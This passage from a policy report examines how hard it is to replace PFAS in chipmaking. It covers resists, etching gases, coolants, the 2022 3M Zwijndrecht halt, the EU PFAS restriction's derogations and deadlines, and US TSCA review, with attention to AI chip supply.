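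The last fluorinated carbon in a photoacid generator is the hardest to remove. Ober and colleagues wrote in 2022 that fluorine-free versions of the usual acids had repeatedly proved inadequate in resists for 193-nanometre light. IBM announced a different kind of fluorine-free generator in 2010, but as far as they knew it never reached the market. Zhou and colleagues cite a comparison of polymer-bound generators in which one with fluorine right beside the acid group produced acid more efficiently than three alternatives. A less efficient generator needs a longer exposure, so the lithography tool prints fewer wafers an hour.

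Ober and colleagues still thought it very likely that equally good fluorine-free alternatives would spread in the coming years. The consortium was much less optimistic in its estimate a year later, although the chip industry had paid for both documents.

### What PFAS-free resists achieve

Suppliers have made the most progress with the older light sources. Qnity, a materials company with roots in DuPont, sells a fluorine-free resist for 248-nanometre light. *R&D 100 Winner Spotlight* (Buntz, 2026) reports that about 30 Qnity scientists developed it in under three years, while the industry had projected five to ten. Qnity's published test image shows holes 300 nanometres wide, which is very coarse for an AI processor. I-Connect007 reports that the company has since extended its fluorine-free range to 193-nanometre immersion lithography and is still developing an EUV version.

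Immersion tools shine light through a film of water, so the resist also has to repel water, and PFAS normally make it do so. Fujifilm (2025) announced a PFAS-free immersion resist that gave high yields on 28-nanometre metal wiring, a process common in car and industrial chips. Nine months later, Fujifilm (2026) announced another that uses no fluorinated raw materials and that the company says is suitable for the advanced processes that make AI chips. Customers are evaluating samples. If they confirm the results, chemists will have solved a problem that seemed nearly insoluble in 2022.

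For EUV, the best evidence comes from the Belgian research institute imec, which began looking for PFAS-free materials in 2023 at the request of large companies in the industry. By April 2025 it had tested resists on lines with a 32-nanometre pitch (the distance from one line to the next) and on contact holes with a 36-nanometre pitch. Some PFAS-free resists tolerated process variations at least as well as the PFAS-based reference, but they did worse on some other measures, including defect control. One of the two people who reported these results belongs to the PFAS Consortium, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated how easy replacement is. The resists that imec calls PFAS-free may still contain fluorine, because its rating system doesn't count fluorine attached to aromatic rings.

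PFAS are harder to replace when the patterns are finer. In imec's tests at a 32-nanometre pitch, one PFAS-free rinse worked about as well as the standard one, while another left lines that collapsed at random. *PFAS-free EUV rinse for advanced technology nodes* (Fallica, Heo and colleagues, 2024) reports that when more than 25 liquids were screened at a 24-nanometre pitch, the usual explanation of why lines collapse no longer fitted the results. A fab making the newest processors therefore can't assume that a material that works at a 32-nanometre pitch will also work on its most finely patterned layers.

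Fluorinated acid generators have problems under EUV light, which carries enough energy to knock electrons out of the resist and set off unwanted reactions. In *Unraveling the Reaction Mechanisms in a Chemically Amplified EUV Photoresist*, Galleni, Singh and colleagues (2025) exposed a model resist and measured the electrons that came off it. The fluorine signals weakened after a high dose, and simulations linked this to the breakdown of the part of the generator that becomes the acid. Such damage could be one source of defects. *More is not always better* (2026) describes a generator that was chosen because it absorbs EUV light strongly, but that performed worse than expected because the light broke it apart. These experiments weaken the assumption that more fluorine means a better resist, but neither shows that a fluorine-free generator would do better.

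On some layers, chipmakers could also avoid photoacid generators altogether by using metal-oxide resists, which are typically based on tin and contain no PFAS in their current forms. *Imec boosts metal-oxide resist performance* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that these resists have better resolution and produce smoother lines than conventional ones, and that imec made them 15 to 20% faster by adding oxygen during the bake. They work best on very fine patterns, which are the hardest for PFAS-free conventional resists. But fabs still use conventional resists for most layers, and *More is not always better* notes that an improved conventional resist would require fewer changes to existing equipment.

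Fluorine-free substitutes for the other lithography materials also vary in how well they work. Fluorinated surfactants help resists coat a wafer evenly, and Ober and colleagues found few fluorine-free ones that worked as well. They also doubted that fluorine-free materials could replace the anti-reflective coatings on top of the resist, because few of them bend light so little. But SPIE's *Getting PFAS out of lithography materials* describes a fluorine-free coating that controlled the size of printed features better than its fluorinated counterpart.

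The consortium's estimate of more than 25 years for photoacid generators now looks too long for many layers, but it hasn't yet been proved wrong for the most demanding ones. As of January 2026, *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found virtually no fluorine-free equivalents at commercial scale for the finest patterns. A resist that works in the laboratory must also be qualified for production. If a fab began trials of Fujifilm's samples in 2026 and needed the three to four years the consortium estimates, it would use the resist in mass production in 2029 or 2030.

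### Etching gases are the hardest to replace

Even if immersion resists succeeded completely, most of a fab's PFAS would remain. TechInsights, which sells analysis to the chip industry, estimates in *Beyond the Resist* that the new immersion materials could replace less than 20% of the materials used in lithography at advanced nodes, and it considers etching a much bigger obstacle.

In the plasma, an etching gas has to break into fluorine, which removes silicon, and fragments containing carbon, which form a protective film on the sides of the hole. The film lets the tool cut straight down without widening the hole. Gases such as nitrogen trifluoride supply fluorine but no carbon, so they can't form this film on their own. A fab that changed the gas would have to adjust the plasma, the tool and the neighbouring process steps together. TechInsights knows of no fluorine-free alternative that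 chipmakers have broadly qualified, and Tyrwhitt Jones found no viable substitute.

AI processors depend heavily on etching. In TechInsights' model, advanced nodes use five to seven times as much fluorinated etching gas as the 28-nanometre node did, but at most 2.2 times as much fluorinated lithography material. Etching increases because more complicated transistors need more cuts. As chips become more advanced, a growing share of the fluorine used to make them therefore goes to etching, where it has no substitute.

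Cleaning deposition chambers without PFAS is easier because cleaning requires fluorine but no protective film. Fabs have cut their use of PFAS for cleaning over more than 30 years, mainly out of concern about greenhouse gases, and many use nitrogen trifluoride. It isn't a PFAS because it contains no carbon, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas and can create PFAS by-products when it reacts with films that contain carbon. Fluorine gas is another option, but it is dangerous to workers.

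Fabs can also keep using the gases but release less of them. *ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri et al., 2025) presents a model that estimates fluorinated emissions from a chip's size and design, its manufacturing process and the fab's practices. The paper reports that the model's estimates came within 5% of measured emissions at real fabs. It applies the model to processors, memory and storage, and uses it to compare ways of reducing emissions, such as making smaller chips, using EUV to avoid some etching steps, and capturing and recycling gas.

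ForgetMeNot is more useful for comparing designs than for judging a ban on PFAS. It calls all the compounds "forever chemicals", but two of the seven main gases it lists, nitrogen trifluoride and sulphur hexafluoride, contain no carbon and so are not PFAS. One of its comparisons also looks badly wrong. It puts the American electronics industry's fluorinated emissions at one million to ten million times the industry's carbon dioxide emissions from energy and materials. By that ratio, if the industry's fluorinated gases caused as much warming as a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, its energy and materials would account for at most one tonne, about as much as a car emits in a few months.

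### Coolants, lubricants, plastics and packaging

Heat-transfer fluids must stay liquid over a wide range of temperatures, must not conduct electricity or burn easily, and must not damage a tool if they leak. Water mixed with glycol works in some tools, but it conducts electricity, and manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment around it. Where no substitute exists, the consortium expects a fab to need from five to more than 15 years to adopt one after it is invented.

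Pumps and robots inside vacuum chambers use fluorinated oils because these hardly evaporate or react. Silicone oil could replace them in principle, but the consortium objects that it gives off more gas and particles and makes equipment fail more often. In lithography tools, a lubricant also has to withstand ultraviolet light, which is why replacing fluorinated oils there is estimated to take more than 25 years.

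Fluoropolymer parts are hard to replace both because of their chemical properties and because the industry's equipment contains millions of them. Many last for more than 25 years, and safety guidelines and insurers often require fluoropolymers in pipes that carry corrosive or flammable chemicals. If a rule banned only new sales, an existing fab could keep its installed pipes but would still need new seals and valves, while a new fab would need to buy all of its fluoropolymer parts.

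There is little independent research on fluids, lubricants and plastics in fabs. ChemSec's *Seek and You Shall Find*, a guide from October 2026, gives examples of potentially safer alternatives already on the market for electronics, but electronics is a much wider field than chipmaking. A plastic that works in a phone or a cable may shed too many particles for a fab. The consortium's estimates for these uses are largely untested, so they deserve less confidence than the evidence on resists, which outside laboratories can check.

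PFAS-free packaging materials are developing faster than the consortium expected. Chip packages contain insulating polymers that have to survive high temperatures and protect the chip from stress. Ober and colleagues knew of a fluorine-free polyimide that insulated well, but they thought its silicone segments would make it too soft for demanding uses. Fujifilm has since developed a PFAS-free polyimide, and in May 2026 it announced that it would exhibit a PFAS-free version of polybenzoxazole, another common insulator (Fujifilm, 2026). These products matter for accelerators, which depend on advanced packaging. Adhesives are probably the hardest packaging problem, and the industry has looked for PFAS-free substitutes for 18 years without success.

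### The phase-out of PFOS

The chip industry has already given up one important PFAS, perfluorooctanesulfonic acid (PFOS), which has a chain of eight fluorinated carbon atoms, is toxic and builds up in living things. Chipmakers began to replace it in the early 2000s, made a joint voluntary commitment through the World Semiconductor Council, and announced in 2011 that they had eliminated it. Tyrwhitt Jones cites this as an example of good practice and attributes its success to the whole industry acting together.

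Substitutes for PFOS were available well before its use in chipmaking ended. Ober (2006) compared a PFOS-free photoacid generator with one based on PFBS, a related chemical with four fluorinated carbons. Resists containing either generator printed features as small as 30 nanometres under EUV light.

Both substitutes still contained fluorinated carbon. The industry largely moved to chains of four carbons or fewer, which kept the acid strong and avoided the substance that worried regulators most. *Developmental Toxicity of Photolithography-Relevant Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* lists a PFBS compound among the chemicals now used in photoacid generators and raises concerns about the toxicity of less-studied PFAS in lithography. Some photoacid generators still entering the market also appear to be PFAS, including those at issue in a lawsuit over US approvals, described in Tom's Hardware's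 *EPA faces lawsuit over claims it fast-tracked approval*.

The episode shows that chipmakers can replace a single PFAS throughout the industry within about a decade when a close chemical relative will do. It is weak evidence that they could replace the whole class as quickly. It also suggests that a rule's wording affects what chemists look for. Banning one molecule encourages suppliers to use the nearest legal alternative, while banning the whole class gives them a reason to develop the fluorine-free resists they are now bringing to market.

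### 3M and the halt at Zwijndrecht

In 2022 chipmakers nearly ran out of a PFAS because regulators acted against a single chemical plant. 3M made coolants for chipmaking at Zwijndrecht, near Antwerp, Belgium. The company halted that production on 8 March, as Patterson (2022) reported, and notified Samsung, SK hynix, TSMC and Intel. Communications Today links the halt to Belgian rules on PFAS emissions. The Star Tribune says the site was partly shut down from late 2021, after tests found high levels of PFAS in the blood of people living nearby.

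The Zwijndrecht plant made about 80% of the world's supply of these coolants, according to the supply-chain consultancy Resilinc. Data Center Dynamics' *Coolant shortage will hit chips and data centers* attributes another 10% to a 3M plant in the United States and 10% to a Solvay plant in Italy. 3M tried to make more in the United States, but the Star Tribune reported that the plant there was too small to cover the loss.

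Chipmakers had enough coolant in stock for one to three months. They also had some time because coolant circulates inside a tool, and a fab mainly replaces what leaks or evaporates. Intel told Savitz (2022) that it was working with 3M on supplies and expected no immediate disruption. 3M got permission to reopen in June and said restarting would take several more weeks, so the interruption lasted longer than even the largest reported stocks were expected to last.

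Forecasts of the damage varied. A director at the chip distributor Avnet Silica told Supply Chain Dive he expected "a massive impact" over the following quarters and years, though the war in Ukraine had also disrupted neon supplies at the time. The stock analyst Ming-Chi Kuo thought the effect on daily chip production was minimal. Resilinc found little or no effect on some coolant buyers and probably significant effects on others.

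No published figures seem to isolate the effect on chip output. A long stoppage at a leading fab would have been hard to hide, so a large loss is unlikely. A small loss could easily have gone unnoticed among the other shortages of 2022.

The halt came close to meeting the three conditions for unplanned compute policy. An emissions rule in Belgium changed how a coolant plant ran that supplied the companies that make most of the world's advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Other coolant plants couldn't make up the loss. Evidence that chip production fell is missing, and stocks may have prevented a fall. A year-long halt would have been a much more serious test.

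3M's later decision to leave the business by the end of 2025 was easier for customers to manage, because it gave them about three years' notice. Other producers could still supply fluorinated fluids, so chipmakers had to qualify new suppliers, and possibly slightly different fluids, but could keep the same basic chemistry. A ban on using PFAS would remove that option, and the consortium thinks redesigning equipment for a different kind of coolant takes eight to more than 14 years, far longer than the notice 3M gave.

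## How the European PFAS restriction treats chip fabrication

The European Union is preparing a single law that would ban almost all PFAS. Exemptions would probably let chipmakers keep using them for 13.5 years after the law enters into force. The EU's two expert committees disagree about the exemptions, and it is unclear whether the exemptions would cover all the seals, machines and solvents that fabs and their suppliers need. The machines matter most for AI compute because fabs in Taiwan and South Korea depend on lithography tools that ASML builds in the Netherlands.

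### From the 2023 proposal to the final opinions

A country that wants to restrict a chemical under REACH sends a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The agency's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) examines the danger to health and the environment, and its Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) examines whether the benefits of a restriction justify its costs. Both committees only advise the European Commission, which drafts the law and puts it to a vote of the member states.

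Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway submitted their proposed PFAS restriction on 13 January 2023. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive restriction ever proposed under REACH. A six-month consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. The five countries used them to write a new version, which was published in 2025 and is over 3,300 pages long. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *What you need to know about the updated PFAS restriction dossier*, a summary by all five countries' authorities, says estimates of PFAS use rose in most sectors because companies had learned more about their own use. The new version also has significantly more exemptions than the original, according to Linklaters' *Revision of EU PFAS restriction proposal*.

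RAC adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) reports that SEAC agreed a draft on 10 March, took comments on it until 25 May, and adopted its final opinion on 19 November. ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) describes SEAC's final opinion as support for a ban with justified exceptions and time to develop alternatives. The draft took the same general approach. ECHA will send both committees' final opinions to the Commission before the end of the year.

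Enes and Mezzasalma, in *Next steps ECHA assessment PFAS universal restriction under REACH*, expect the Commission and the member states to make the final decision on the restriction in 2027. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review don't expect the EU to publish the law until 2029 or 2030.

### What the proposal would ban and what it would exempt

The proposal defines a PFAS as a substance with at least one carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. Fluorine attached to an aromatic ring doesn't count, so the resists that imec rates as PFAS-free could fall outside the definition. Trifluoromethane, a common etching gas, also seems to fall outside it, because its only carbon atom also carries a hydrogen atom. But many of the other etching gases that fabs use have no such hydrogen.

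The ban would cover manufacture, use and sale, including imports. It would apply to products that contain more than 50 parts per million (ppm) of fluorine from PFAS, or that exceed much lower limits for PFAS that are not plastics. PTFE, the fluoropolymer in many fab pipes and seals, is about 76% fluorine by weight, roughly 15,000 times the 50 ppm limit.

Industry asked for fluoropolymers to be excluded from the restriction entirely, but neither committee agreed. According to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), RAC accepts that there is little evidence that fluoropolymers themselves are toxic or mobile, but notes that factories release other PFAS when making them and that waste fluoropolymers can do the same. Chipmakers therefore need an exemption for their plumbing as well as for their resists and gases.

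The five countries compared three options for electronics and semiconductors, which they treat as one sector:

| Option | Emissions avoided, 2025–2055 | Cost to society | The five countries' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban after 18 months | 98% | Very high | Likely not proportionate |
| Ban with derogations, mostly for 6.5 or 13.5 years | 79% | Moderate | Likely proportionate |
| Continued use under emission controls | 72% | Moderate | Likely proportionate |

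The national authorities proposing the restriction prefer a ban with derogations for most sectors. According to slides by ESIA, the chip industry's European trade association, the 2023 proposal listed a potential derogation for the "semiconductor manufacturing process" that would end 13.5 years after the restriction enters into force. The phrase is broad, which suits chipmakers, but it leaves unclear whether the process includes building the tools or making the chemicals.

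In its March draft, SEAC found that derogations for several uses in electronics and semiconductors were justified or likely justified. It found the proposed derogations for wires, cables, connectors and the insulation of electronic components only partly justified. It also recommended a 13.5-year derogation that the five countries had not proposed, for capacitors, waveguides and radio-frequency equipment. AI servers contain many of these parts, so a company that wants to import finished servers would need derogations for more than the chips.

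Mondaq's *ECHA publishes updated PFAS REACH restriction proposal* also lists continued use under emission controls as an option for the sector, and this option deserves more attention than it has received. On the five countries' figures, it would release about 6,600 tonnes more than time-limited derogations over 30 years, or roughly 220 tonnes a year for the whole European electronics sector. However, fabs would not face a date on which an essential gas became illegal. Setting the emission limits would be difficult, since RAC did not have enough information to identify suitable ones even for the plants that make PFAS.

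Under the proposal, an exemption of any length would require some users and importers to report each year on the PFAS they handle. RAC also wants industrial sites to have PFAS management plans that justify each use and record emissions. SEAC thinks the plans could be costly and hard to enforce. Neither duty would reduce a fab's output, but suppliers who keep their resist recipes secret would have to disclose more about them.

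### Why the two committees disagree

RAC treats PFAS as substances with no safe level. They hardly break down, so every release adds to what is already in the environment, and RAC uses total emissions as its measure of risk. By its calculation, a full ban after 18 months would avoid 96% of emissions over 30 years, about 3.3 million tonnes, while the ban with derogations would avoid 76%. The derogations would therefore let out about 700,000 extra tonnes. (The five countries, who calculated emissions differently, think the ban with derogations would avoid 83%.)

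RAC therefore rejects nearly all the derogations for particular sectors, including those for chipmaking. It supports only those for protective equipment, such as emergency workers' clothing, and for the products used to re-treat that equipment.

SEAC agrees that the danger from PFAS justifies action across the EU and that the law should cover them as a class. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* (2026) describes SEAC's task as assessing alternatives, costs and transition periods. SEAC supports a derogation for a use when banning it would cost society more than the avoided emissions are worth.

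The committees disagree less than these positions suggest. RAC does not weigh economic costs, so its rejection of a chip exemption does not mean it found that fabs can manage without PFAS. RAC also recognises that the Commission may grant the exemptions anyway, and recommends conditions for them.

The figures for electronics support SEAC's position. The five countries expect the sector to emit 94,277 tonnes of PFAS from 2025 to 2055 if nothing changes, about 2% of the 4.7 million tonnes from all sectors. Its share of PFAS use is larger, about 8%, presumably because much of its PFAS stays inside cables and equipment. Uses of fluorinated gases, such as refrigeration, account for 38% of emissions. Granting every derogation in electronics would add about 17,900 tonnes of emissions compared with refusing them all, only 3% of what the derogations in all sectors would add on the same figures.

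Chipmaking accounts for only part of that. ESIA's estimate of 108 tonnes a year from cooling fluids and refrigerants in European fabs would come to about 3,200 tonnes over 30 years. The dossier may count some of this under fluorinated gases instead. Lithography would add about 34 tonnes at most. Etching gases would raise the total, but chipmaking would probably still be a small part of the problem the EU is trying to solve.

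SEAC considers the derogations it supports necessary but possibly insufficient, because some uses of PFAS are still unknown or poorly documented. This supports ESIA's warning that an omitted seal or lubricant could stop a production line. The final text may therefore not exempt everything a fab uses, even though SEAC supports exempting chips.

### When the deadlines would fall

All the deadlines run from the day the law enters into force. SEAC describes derogations as lasting 5 or 12 years, while the five countries describe the same periods as 6.5 or 13.5 years because they include the 18-month transition that everyone gets. The table shows the deadlines for two assumed start dates, one close to the official timetable and one close to the lawyers' forecast.

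| Event | Law in force on 1 January 2028 | Law in force on 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| General ban begins | 1 July 2029 | 1 July 2031 |
| Shorter derogations end | 1 July 2034 | 1 July 2036 |
| Longer derogations end | 1 July 2041 | 1 July 2043 |

The five countries generally propose a 12-year period, rather than 5 years, where research has found no possible alternative or where certifying a known one would take more than 6.5 years. SEAC accepted the two periods on practical grounds but noted that their lengths were rather arbitrary. Neither period is a forecast of when a particular substitute will be ready.

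For some chipmaking uses, the industry's own forecasts for replacing PFAS run past the 2041 deadline. Tyrwhitt Jones compiled the forecasts in 2023, when the industry expected replacing photoacid generators to take more than 25 years, which means until after 2048. It expected to replace most other lithography materials between 2038 and some time after 2043. Progress on PFAS-free resists since 2023 makes the deadline look manageable for many layers, but the industry has given no date for replacing etching gases.

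The 2041 deadline would affect companies' plans well in advance. Since a new process takes about ten years to reach mass production, chemists would have to start on a PFAS-free one by about 2031. A European fab that opened in 2034 would have seven years of guaranteed access to etching gas, which is a short time to recover a $20 billion investment.

An extension would remove the problem, but the proposal does not guarantee one. The five countries admit that in many cases research into alternatives has not begun. They suggest that a review clause could prevent harm if alternatives are not ready in time, but leave it to the Commission to add one. That clause may matter more for investment in fabs than whether the first exemption lasts 12 or 15 years.

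### Where a fab could still be caught

The five countries sorted PFAS by end use into 23 sectors. They added eight of these after the 2023 consultation, including seals, machinery and "broader industrial uses" such as solvents. A fab needs products from at least three of the eight. ECHA (2026) confirmed in its June slides that the committees had taken the eight sectors into account but had not evaluated them in detail.

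It is unclear which sector a valve inside an etching tool belongs to. ECHA's *PFAS use mapping* (2026), for example, excludes the equipment used to make cosmetics from the cosmetics sector. If the final law treated chipmaking tools the same way, the use of PFAS in their parts would depend on the derogations for machinery and seals.

Those derogations are on weaker ground than the one for chips. The five countries rated a full ban on PFAS in seals and machinery as likely not proportionate. But they also rated the alternatives as not effective enough, because the derogations would avoid only 66% of emissions in each sector, and their minimum was 70%. None of the options passed. (They did not apply the minimum strictly everywhere, since they approved a ban with derogations for lubricants that would avoid 62%.)

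In its March draft, SEAC proposed a temporary derogation for all the uses that the five countries had assessed in the eight sectors, lasting until those uses are properly evaluated. This would prevent them from stopping suddenly in 2029, but equipment makers would have no fixed end date to plan around, and a use that the five countries had missed might not qualify.

A company that makes photoresist for an exempt fab could keep buying the PFAS it needs as ingredients, because the proposal extends each derogation up the supply chain to starting materials and intermediates. The extension does not cover PFAS in the supplier's equipment, or solvents and auxiliary chemicals that don't end up in the final product. A resist maker with a fluoropolymer-lined tank, for example, would need a separate derogation for the lining.

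Companies could continue to make PFAS for exempt uses and for export if they met emission limits. From 6.5 years after the restriction enters into force, a plant could release no more than 0.01% of its yearly production. A tighter limit of 0.0036% would apply to many fluoropolymer plants from the end of 2030. RAC could not tell whether plants can meet these limits, and SEAC wants limits that are technically and economically feasible.

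The permission to export means chipmakers in Asia could still buy European fluorochemicals. But when the plant at Zwijndrecht, which had few competitors, failed to satisfy a regulator and halted production, a coolant shortage followed. An emission limit that closed such a plant would affect fabs worldwide, including those in countries without any PFAS ban.

**Spare parts.** The five countries would let companies fit PFAS spare parts to existing machines for up to 20 years. A new fab could not use this exemption to equip itself. SEAC agrees that some exemption for spare parts is needed but does not support the current wording, because it would apply even where a PFAS-free part exists. SEAC also wants the definition of spare parts to exclude consumables. Fabs replace some seals and filters so often that a regulator could reasonably call them consumables, and fabs would then need another exemption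 for them.

**Imported chips and equipment.** The ban on sales would apply to a Taiwanese accelerator or an American etching tool once someone placed it on the European market. If a derogation covered chipmaking but not the PFAS left in chip packages, a European fab could make a chip with PFAS, but a European data centre could not import a similar one. The Commission would have no reason to want this result and could prevent it with a short addition to the derogation.

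A European PFAS ban could most directly reduce the world's supply of AI chips through ASML, which assembles its EUV lithography machines at Veldhoven. Installing parts that contain PFAS there would be a use of PFAS inside the EU, even if the finished machine went to Taiwan. The five countries' summary mentions export only in connection with companies that make PFAS, so ASML could not safely assume that exported machines would be exempt.

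If ASML lost access to an essential seal in mid-2029, fabs that already had their EUV machines could keep running as long as they could get parts, but chipmakers could not equip new leading-edge lines or buy the machines from another supplier. That would meet all three conditions for unplanned compute policy.

A deliberate ban that covers ASML is also unlikely. SEAC's temporary derogation would probably protect the company at first. The five countries expect all machinery in Europe to emit 1,265 tonnes of PFAS over 30 years, less than 0.03% of the total, so refusing an exemption would reduce emissions very little. The Netherlands is one of the countries behind the proposal, and its government has a strong reason to check that the text exempts ASML. A drafting mistake that lasts a few months, or years of doubt about when the derogation will end, seems more likely.

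REACH generally exempts scientific research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, so imec could still test fluorinated resists in Belgium under the restriction. Larger trials to prepare a process for production would need their own derogation, and SEAC does not support a general one.

### What happened with PFHxA

Chipmakers have been through a similar procedure for perfluorohexanoic acid (PFHxA), a PFAS with a chain of six carbon atoms, and related substances. The committees also considered a 12-year derogation for semiconductors in that case. According to questions that ESIA put to the Commission, the committees wrote that an extension would be justified only if manufacturers gave more detail about their efforts to replace the chemicals and prepared detailed substitution plans. ESIA asked how such a review would work and whether a definition of "Semiconductors and semiconductor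 related equipment" included the machines that make chips. ASML now faces much the same uncertainty.

In 2024 the EU adopted a much narrower restriction, which covers firefighting foams and consumer products such as clothing, food packaging and cosmetics. It does not restrict chipmaking, so chipmakers did not need the derogation. Its limits for footwear, clothing and cosmetics began to apply in October 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *PFAS restrictions in footwear, clothing and cosmetics come into force in EU*.

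This is encouraging for chipmakers because it shows that the Commission can drop a whole industry from a restriction after the committees have finished. But the Commission may not do so again, because the new proposal is meant to cover every use that the law does not exempt, and White & Case expects the Commission to keep that approach.

The PFHxA restriction is a better guide to timing. The Commission had both committees' opinions in 2022 and took about two years to turn them into law. If it took about as long with the much larger PFAS restriction, it would adopt it in late 2028 or 2029, closer to the lawyers' forecast than to the official one. The chip exemption would then last until about 2042 or 2043.

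### Objections from environmental groups

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental organisations, wants few derogations and strict time limits on those that remain. In *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), it asks policymakers to apply the precautionary principle where evidence is uncertain, which would mean acting against PFAS without waiting for industry to fill the gaps in its data.

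The EEB has a point about missing data. Chipmakers and their suppliers know more than anyone else about which PFAS they use, and they keep much of that information secret. If companies could get exemptions because data was missing, they would have less reason to collect or disclose it. But some of the data is missing because even toolmakers struggle to trace PFAS through their parts. A temporary exemption that lapses unless companies report their PFAS uses would deal with both problems better than refusing an exemption.

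Environmentalists also fear that exemptions will become permanent. ECOticias writes that authorities must stop transition periods from becoming indefinite. The history of PFOS, a chemical that chipmakers eventually gave up under pressure, gives this view some support.

The industry replies that setting a deadline won't produce substitutes that don't exist. Radovan, in *Global Electronics Association Submits Updated Position on ECHA PFAS Restrictions*, argues that PFAS with critical functions, including fluoropolymers, have no technically viable alternatives, and calls for a proportionate, risk-based approach. This argument is convincing for etching gases, but for resists it is weaker than it was in 2023. The industry would make a better case by asking for different deadlines for different uses.

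The condition the committees attached to PFHxA would address many of both sides' concerns. A fab could get more time for an etching gas by showing what it had tried and how it planned to replace the gas. It would lose the exemption for a resist once a good substitute was on the market. Investors would still face some uncertainty, but less than with a fixed end date.

A strict law would also need inspectors. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) reports that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce the PFAS restrictions already in chemicals law. A large fab could hardly evade a ban, since it holds permits, employs compliance staff and has too much money at stake to use banned chemicals. Importers of seals, valves and cables could do so much more easily, and the five countries acknowledge that authorities still have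 trouble tracing PFAS in imports.

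## Other chemical rules: new-substance approval, product limits and fluorinated gases

The European PFAS restriction is still a proposal, but chipmakers must already follow several other chemical laws. The United States reviews new chemicals before a fab may buy them, the EU limits the lead in chip packages, and both are phasing down some fluorinated gases that fabs use for etching. The laws on lead and gases exempt the most important chipmaking uses, but the American review has no general exemption for chipmaking and can delay a new material by years.

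### How the United States approves a new chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a review of any chemical that isn't on the official US inventory. This affects fabs more than most factories, because each generation of chips needs new materials. Isaacs (2026), in *Testimony of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA)*, adds that many process chemicals have no "drop-in" replacements, because toolmakers design their machines around those chemicals. A fab that copies a process from Taiwan therefore usually needs the same chemicals.

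The review has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer or importer sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts production or imports.
2. The EPA assesses the risk. The law gives it 90 days, which it can extend to 180.
3. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may sell it freely. If the EPA finds that it may present such a risk, or lacks the information to judge, it issues an order with restrictions. Companies usually agree to these terms in a "consent order".
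4. The EPA then normally writes a "significant new use rule", so that other companies can't ignore the same restrictions.

EPA's (2024) template for these orders requires the company to submit toxicity tests before it makes more than a set number of kilograms of the chemical. The company can sell the chemical before the tests are done, but it must give workers protective equipment and either supply respirators or keep the chemical's concentration in workplace air below a limit.

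The EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. Its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that, of 2,267 notices completed between June 2016 and April 2025, the agency allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions, allowed 1,001 with restrictions and blocked 23. A federal appeals court threw out nine of the 23 orders blocking chemicals. But companies withdrew 466 notices, about one in five, some presumably because they expected a refusal or were tired of waiting.

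The EPA now restricts almost all new substances. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the agency made only 13 unrestricted findings in roughly the first half of 2026, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. Richard Engler, who spent 17 years at the EPA and now speaks for a coalition of chemical companies, told the Senate that the agency waives restrictions only for substances of low hazard to both health and the environment. A photoacid generator is unlikely to qualify because it has to release a very strong acid to work.

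### How long the review takes

Most reviews of new chemicals miss the legal deadline of 90 days. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 453 new chemicals under review in late May 2026, of which 416 were past the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The council lobbies for chemical makers, but the EPA's own count was similar, at 427 notices in April 2025.

Part of the delay comes from the companies. By the EPA's count, 136 of the 427 notices were waiting on them, 55 for more information and 81 for a signature on an order. Companies may hesitate to sign because they dislike an order's terms, so strict rules may contribute to this part of the backlog too.

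The evidence that reviews are getting faster is weak. Bergeson & Campbell, a chemical-regulation law firm, reports that the EPA took less than six months on average over 18 notices that it both received and decided in fiscal 2025, compared with several years for all notices. But counting only notices received and decided in the same fiscal year excludes any review that took longer than a year, so the average for those 18 was bound to be low. The EPA also completed fewer reviews in fiscal 2025 (135) than in 2024 (165).

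The programme could also lose funding. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said at a March 2026 hearing that company fees pay for a quarter of the programme. The EPA's authority to collect those fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it.

The EPA has a faster route, the low-volume exemption, for chemicals that a company makes or imports in amounts of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. The agency is supposed to decide on these exemptions in 30 days, although Beveridge & Diamond note that it often takes longer. Chip chemicals would easily fit under the limit. The European industry estimates that Europe's fabs together use 2,248 kilograms of PFAS a year in lithography, less than a quarter of the limit.

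But PFAS are not eligible for the low-volume route. A supplier with a new PFAS-based photoacid generator has to file a full notice and wait in the long queue, while one with a fluorine-free generator can apply for the short review. This gives suppliers a reason to develop PFAS-free resists, at least for the American market, but it doesn't help fabs where no substitute works.

### The fast track for data-centre chemicals

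In September 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it would prioritise new chemicals for large data-centre projects and the components they need, starting with notices received on 29 September. President Trump's order on data centres lists semiconductors among those components, so a new photoresist could qualify in principle.

A resist maker would struggle to qualify for priority review in practice. The EPA asks the applicant to identify the data centre that will use the chemical or component. Jones Day's *EPA Prioritizes TSCA Review of New Chemicals Used in Data Centers* (2025) quotes the agency as also requiring "a tangible relationship" between the applicant and a company involved in planning the project. A coolant supplier can easily meet this test, but a resist maker sells to a fab, which makes processors for a chip designer, and the finished accelerators may go to hundreds of data centres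 that have not been chosen yet.

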